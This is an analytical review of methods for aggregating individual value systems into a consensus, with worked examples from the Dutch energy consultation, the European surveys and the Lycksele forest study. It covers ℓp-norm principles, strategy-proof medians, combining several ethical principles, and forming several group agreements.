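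The people who answered the European survey could not have misreported their values to shift the consensus, but governments could have if they had submitted the numbers. Czechia alone could have lowered the egalitarian consensus from 0.58 to 0.47, and put permissiveness first, by reporting 0 instead of 0.22. Georgia could have responded by reporting 1, which would have moved the consensus to 0.50. Once both sides exaggerate as much as they can, the egalitarian result is the middle of the scale regardless of what anyone thinks, which is also where the Dutch rankings ended up without any dishonesty.

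At p = 2, one resident among 795 has very little influence, but an organised group could have some. About 100 residents who rank nature first and cost-effectiveness second could make the two values tie by moving cost-effectiveness to last place. They could only do this indirectly, through their points and written reasons.

The median's resistance to exaggeration is a classic result in voting theory. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered choices on a single scale where each person has one favourite point and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point on either side. He showed that every rule that treats everyone alike, is efficient, and never rewards a false answer takes the median of people's answers and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than people.

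The fixed ballots allow results other than the ordinary median. Adding four ballots of 5 to the marks 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 gives a median of 5, the same as the egalitarian consensus, and it stays at 5 if the 9 becomes a 10. But whoever runs the consultation has largely chosen the result in advance, because with these ballots it is always 5 unless all five people give marks below 5 or all five give marks above it.

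A decision-maker could also aim for a higher p but use the median to encourage honest answers. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that the median's ℓp distance is at most 2^(1 − 1/p) times the smallest possible distance. This limit is 1.41 for p = 2 and 1.59 for p = 3, and the corresponding limit for p = ∞ is 2. No other rule that rewards honesty can guarantee a lower limit without using chance. The median may usually be much closer to the best answer than these limits suggest. For the five marks, it is only about 5 per cent worse than the best answer at p = 2, though it is 75 per cent worse at p = ∞.

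Value systems involve many items, and the theory for more than one item is newer. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) covers locations on a plane, which correspond to two items. Taking the median of each coordinate separately still gives people no reason to lie. When p is at least 2, the guarantee is the same as on a line, and for any lower p it is 1.41.

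The utilitarian consensus already takes the median of each item, so it also resists exaggeration as long as the organisers handle ties carefully. With an even number of people, there may be a range of equally good medians. Feigenbaum and colleagues always choose the lower of the two middle answers. Averaging the two would bring back the problem of the two people at 0 and 1, even though it would seem fairer.

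Choosing partly at random can improve the guarantee. Chan and colleagues analyse a rule that selects the average of all answers half the time and one randomly chosen person's answer the other half. The rule gives people no reason to lie, and at p = 2 its expected distance is at most 1.21 times the minimum. A council that used it would have to accept a 50 per cent chance of adopting a single resident's value system.

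## Using several ethical principles, or several agreements, instead of one

A single p applies the same way of compromising to everybody. Salas-Molina's 2023 paper instead combines several values of p in one calculation. Later researchers have asked people which principle they prefer, or let a divided group settle on more than one value system.

### Adding principles together

The model of Salas-Molina and colleagues looks for the consensus x that minimises

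Σₚ λₚ · ‖Ax − b‖ₚ

The sum runs over the chosen principles, ‖Ax − b‖ₚ is the ℓp distance for each one, and λₚ is its importance. If three factions favour p = 1, p = 2 and p = ∞, each λₚ could be the size of the faction that favours that p. Each principle applies to everyone's residuals, so a faction that favours p = ∞ adds weight to the most distant opinion, whoever holds it.

González-Pachón and Romero had already added distances in this way for their own principles. Salas-Molina and colleagues show that plain addition fails, using data from a consultation on a forest plan in Lycksele, Sweden. Seven people who use the forest for leisure compared five criteria in pairs. The smallest possible distance is 184.17 for p = 1, which adds up all the residuals, but only 4 for p = ∞, which uses a single residual. So when both principles had equal importance, the combined consensus was exactly the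 p = 1 consensus.

The p = 1 consensus has a total disagreement of 184.17 and a largest residual of 6, which add up to 190.17. Another consensus has a largest residual of 4 and a total disagreement of about 198, calculated from its mean residual, so its sum is about 202. Adding the two measures gives a one-point change in the largest residual the same weight as a one-point change in total disagreement. The second consensus has the higher sum because it lowers the largest residual by 2 but raises total disagreement by about 14.

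The same thing happens with any odd number of people who have equal weights. Moving the consensus one point away from the median on an item takes it further from more people than it brings it closer to, so the total rises by at least one point, while the largest residual falls by at most one point. With an even number of people, p = ∞ can only break ties between medians.

The paper's remedy is to solve the problem for each p separately, record the smallest distance ηₚ, and then minimise the sum of ‖Ax − b‖ₚ / ηₚ. Each term then equals 1 at its minimum. The p = 1 consensus scores 184.17/184.17 + 6/4 = 2.5, and the alternative scores about 198/184.17 + 4/4 = 2.07, so the alternative is preferred.

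The new problem is still convex as long as any constraints on the consensus are convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Each distance is a convex function, and convex functions stay convex when they are divided by positive constants (here the ηₚ, which are fixed before the last step begins) and added together. The extra computation is modest, since three principles require four calculations instead of one.

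The re-weighted formula replaces λₚ with 1/ηₚ, so every principle counts the same however many people favour it. A user who wants the number of supporters to matter would have to use λₚ/ηₚ.

Terms of equal size also don't guarantee equal influence. For the marks 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, the smallest total is 9 and the smallest possible maximum is 4. Moving the consensus from 2 to 3 adds 3/9 to the p = 1 term and takes only 1/4 off the p = ∞ term. The re-weighted consensus therefore stays at 2, the same as under p = 1 alone. If the terms are also weighted by faction size, the consensus stays at 2 until more than 57 per cent of people favour p = ∞, then jumps to 5.

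### The cost of protecting outliers

Salas-Molina and colleagues report these residuals for the Lycksele data, with re-weighting wherever there is more than one principle:

| Principles | Largest residual | Mean residual | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 1.05 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| ∞ | 4.00 | 3.03 | 1.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 5.78 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| 1 and ∞ | 4.00 | 1.13 | 1.92 |
| 2 and ∞ | 4.00 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
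| 1, 2 and ∞ | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.70 |

They read the combinations as balanced mixtures of their parts. The results also suggest that protecting the most distant opinion doesn't require the near tripling of the mean residual that occurs between p = 1 and p = ∞. Combining 1 and ∞ gives exactly the same protection as p = ∞ alone, with a mean residual of 1.13.

Many solutions share the smallest possible maximum of 4, and setting p = ∞ does not by itself favour those close to everybody else. The software happened to return a bad one. Protecting the outlier here raises the mean by about 0.08 points per judgement, not 1.98. The re-weighted consensus has the lowest mean of any consensus with a maximum of 4, since one with a lower mean would also have had a lower re-weighted sum. A decision-maker could get the same answer by first finding the smallest maximum and then minimising the total among the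 solutions that reach it.

This doesn't help with the egalitarian results for the Dutch consultation. There, p = ∞ allowed only one solution, so the flat ranking was a real drawback.

The Lycksele test also covers only seven people, all from one group of forest users, and the authors say that other data might give different results. They chose the combinations of principles themselves and did not ask the recreationists which principle they favoured.

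### Asking people which principle they prefer

Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024) proposed, as future work, letting each person choose their own ethical principle. Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025) implemented a version of this in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method, HCVA, takes each person's value system and a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they prefer egalitarianism to utilitarianism. It derives a single p from those numbers and uses it to combine the value systems.

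Combining people's preferences about principles requires a principle too. HCVA aggregates these preferences with p = 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on until the result hardly changes, averages all the results, and adopts the p whose result is closest to that average. This replaces the choice of p with the choice of a rule for finding p. Trevorrow and Ajmeri admit that some bias remains, because the stopping rule affects the answer. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make the general point in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that aggregating people's views only moves moral choices elsewhere and can't replace them.

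If the rule works as published, it would oddly give the same p to a strongly egalitarian society and to a utilitarian one with exactly the opposite preferences. If everyone reverses their preference, so that 0.8 for egalitarianism becomes 0.2, every aggregated result flips in the same way, and so does the average. The same p therefore still gives the result closest to the average.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested HCVA on 2016 data from the European Social Survey, treating each of 23 countries as one participant. The two values were tradition and hedonism, and the action was an EU-wide social benefit scheme. For the principle, they used agreement with the statement that differences in living standards should be small in a fair society. Someone could agree with that statement without wanting extreme opinions to count for more in an average.

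Each country then "voted" for the consensus closest to its own value system:

| Method | p | First-choice votes | Median residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 0.318 |
| Transition point | 2.2 | 7 | 0.062 |
| HCVA | 2.5 | 10 | 0.114 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 1 | 0.651 |
| Salas-Molina and colleagues' model | several | 1 | 0.076 |

When the countries ranked all five results, HCVA also won narrowly, with 76 points to the transition point's 70. With individual respondents as participants, its lead in first choices grew to 23,004 against 11,119. But the two value systems are almost the same. To two decimals, the preference for tradition over hedonism is 0.36 under HCVA and 0.35 at the transition point, and the judgements of the benefit scheme are identical.

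The result for Salas-Molina's model deserves little weight. Trevorrow and Ajmeri report the same consensus for it as for the egalitarian method, to two decimals, but the median residuals are 0.076 and 0.651, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri also invented eight sets of preferences about principles to test when HCVA works. It came first in only one, where each country's principle was strongly in line with its values. The transition point came first in the other seven, by 15 first choices to 4 when all countries leaned utilitarian and by 11 to 6 when all leaned egalitarian. When countries ranked every result, HCVA still beat the fixed extremes of 1 and 10 in all eight sets. So a moderate p clearly helps, but the case for finding it by asking people is weak.

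HCVA might do better on a different test. In one of Trevorrow and Ajmeri's examples, a utilitarian called Charlie wants a metro station near his house. If the city builds stations only where most people live, Charlie doesn't get his station, but the city decides in the way he believes is right. Votes based on distance from people's own values don't measure whether people agree with how a decision was made, which is the main reason to ask about their principles.

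People could also lie about their ethical principle. Someone who expects to be in the minority can claim to be an egalitarian to give their own values more influence. Trevorrow and Ajmeri rule this out by assuming that people answer without regard to their own position.

### Matching the method to the decision

In *Finding Our Moral Values* (2025), Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso argue that the right aggregation method depends on the alignment problem. Serramia also co-wrote the 2022 conference paper, so this criticism comes partly from within the group. Their main example is participatory budgeting, where residents propose and vote on ways to spend public money. Only about 6.5 per cent of Parisians voted in the city's 2023 round, and wealthier people tend to benefit when turnout is low. A value system for the whole population could help correct the result.

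For choosing p, they suggest:

- p = 1 when value systems are similar, or when turnout is high and representative;
- p = ∞ when opinions are far apart or a minority needs special care, as with replacing stairs by ramps;
- a value in between to make up for low turnout among poorer residents, although they concede that finding the right one is hard.

The flat Dutch ranking is a reason to be cautious about the second suggestion. The third is also poorly targeted, because a higher p gives more influence to unusual opinions, which helps poorer residents only if their opinions are unusual. Giving underrepresented residents larger social influence weights would address turnout directly.

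Their advice on handling different interpretations of a value is more useful. Some people think security requires gun control, and others think it requires owning a gun. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) point out in *Finding our common moral values*, an earlier version of the guidelines, that both sides may rank security first. The consensus will then also rank it first, but with an averaged meaning that neither side recognises. Abia Alonso and colleagues would combine people's interpretations only when the differences are small. Otherwise they would split the value into "personal security" and "public security", get people to agree on a definition first, or produce several consensuses.

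They also distinguish general methods from ones built for a particular decision. The ℓp method is general, needs little computation and is ready to use, but a consensus close to everyone's values may still lead to decisions that few people would make. They propose a principle, Minimal Decision Divergence, which compares value systems by the decisions they lead to. In a participatory budget, each resident's value system would lead to a list of projects to fund, and the best consensus would be the one whose list is most like the residents' lists. This would deal with the mismatch that can arise when the ℓp method combines rankings and matrices separately. Nobody had built such a method when they wrote, and they warn that the computation may be too hard.

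If a town can't afford a detailed survey, they suggest that a citizens' panel could discuss and draft a shared value system. Discussion can produce a compromise that people accept voluntarily, rather than one imposed by a formula. But the outcome depends on who takes part, and discussion can push people to conform or adopt more extreme positions. The Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds, avoids some of these problems.

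### Forming several agreements

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) argues against a single consensus because it may represent nobody well in a divided population, and people have no way to reject it. The first point comes from *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023). Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar also co-wrote that paper, so the inventors of the ℓp method had seen the problem themselves.

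In the new method, each person has a matrix, a set of weights for the values, and two limits on how far they are willing to move, one for each. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Two people become neighbours if their matrices and weights are closer together than the stricter of their limits.
2. Everyone moves a little towards their neighbours and a little back towards their own original view.
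3. Neighbours who are now too far apart separate, and people who have come close enough connect.
4. The last two steps repeat until each connected group shares one value system.

A gap counts more when it concerns a value the person cares about. The formula divides each gap by one minus the person's weight for that value, then squares the result. A one-point gap on safety counts as 6.25 for someone who gives safety a weight of 0.6, but only about 2 for someone who gives it 0.3. In the paper's example, four friends grade a private car for safety at 7, 3, 3 and 1. If all four were in one group, the agreed grade would be about 3.1 instead of the plain mean of 3.5, because the friend who cares most about safety gave a 3.

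Since the formula squares the gaps, each group in effect uses p = 2 with these extra weights. The method replaces one consensus with several but still applies the same ethical principle to every group. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues list a choice of principles as future work.

They tried the method on 876 value systems from the Dutch energy consultation, slightly more than the 795 in the 2024 paper. They set everyone's limits from the distances between participants:

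| Limit | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| First quartile of distances | 45 |
| Median | 8 |
| Third quartile | 3 |
| Maximum | 1 |

Of the 45 groups, one was large and most of the others contained a single person. The authors prefer the eight groups, in which the average distance between members' matrices was 0.84, compared with 2.47 across all participants. A single consensus would hide conflicts between these groups. For example, becoming a major energy supplier is the top option in one and the last in another.

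Residents were also closer to their group's value system than to the utilitarian or egalitarian consensus. That is partly automatic, because smaller groups fit their members better, and giving each of the 876 residents their own group would produce a perfect fit. The comparison also leaves out the ordinary p = 2 consensus, which is the most similar to the new method. The published results don't give the sizes of the eight groups, so a council can't tell whether a group represents many residents or only a few.

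The power to refuse is untested as well. Nobody asked the residents how far they would move, and the number of groups depends almost entirely on the limits the researchers chose for them. The limits also apply to the current distance between neighbours, not to how far people have moved from their original views, so someone in a long chain of neighbours could drift well past their own limit in small steps. The method therefore doesn't guarantee Minimal Decision Divergence, although the authors say the limits implement it. Even a small change in a value system can reverse a decision.

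With median limits, the 36 countries in the European Values Study split into two groups. One was mainly Eastern European, along with Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mainly Western European and more permissive. The paper describes the religious group as more favourable to both divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples, but the labels seem to be mixed up.

Other researchers start from people's choices instead of finished value systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes a method that learns one shared meaning for each value and a small set of value systems, each for a different group. In its test on travel, the groups also reflected the purpose of people's trips, such as shopping or business. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same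 structure for a system that learns from feedback on its actions. Shared meanings make the groups easier to compare, but these methods can't represent disagreements like the one over whether a bike lane is safe. The 2025 paper acknowledges that people in multicultural societies may not share one meaning for each value.

Lera-Leri and colleagues had planned something similar in 2024. They wanted to find communities with similar value systems, compute a consensus for each, and then combine those into one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues don't combine them. They suggest that if the groups turn out to live in different areas, the municipality could adopt different policies in each. A decision that binds everyone, such as whether the municipality should become a major energy supplier, would still require a single consensus.

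The effect of grouping people into communities depends on how much weight each community gets. Suppose the people who gave the marks 1, 1, 2 and 2 form one community and the person who gave the 9 forms another. At p = 2, the community results are 1.5 and 9. Weighting the communities by size gives a final result of 3, the same as without communities. Weighting them equally gives 5.25, because the one dissenter then has as much influence as the other four people together.
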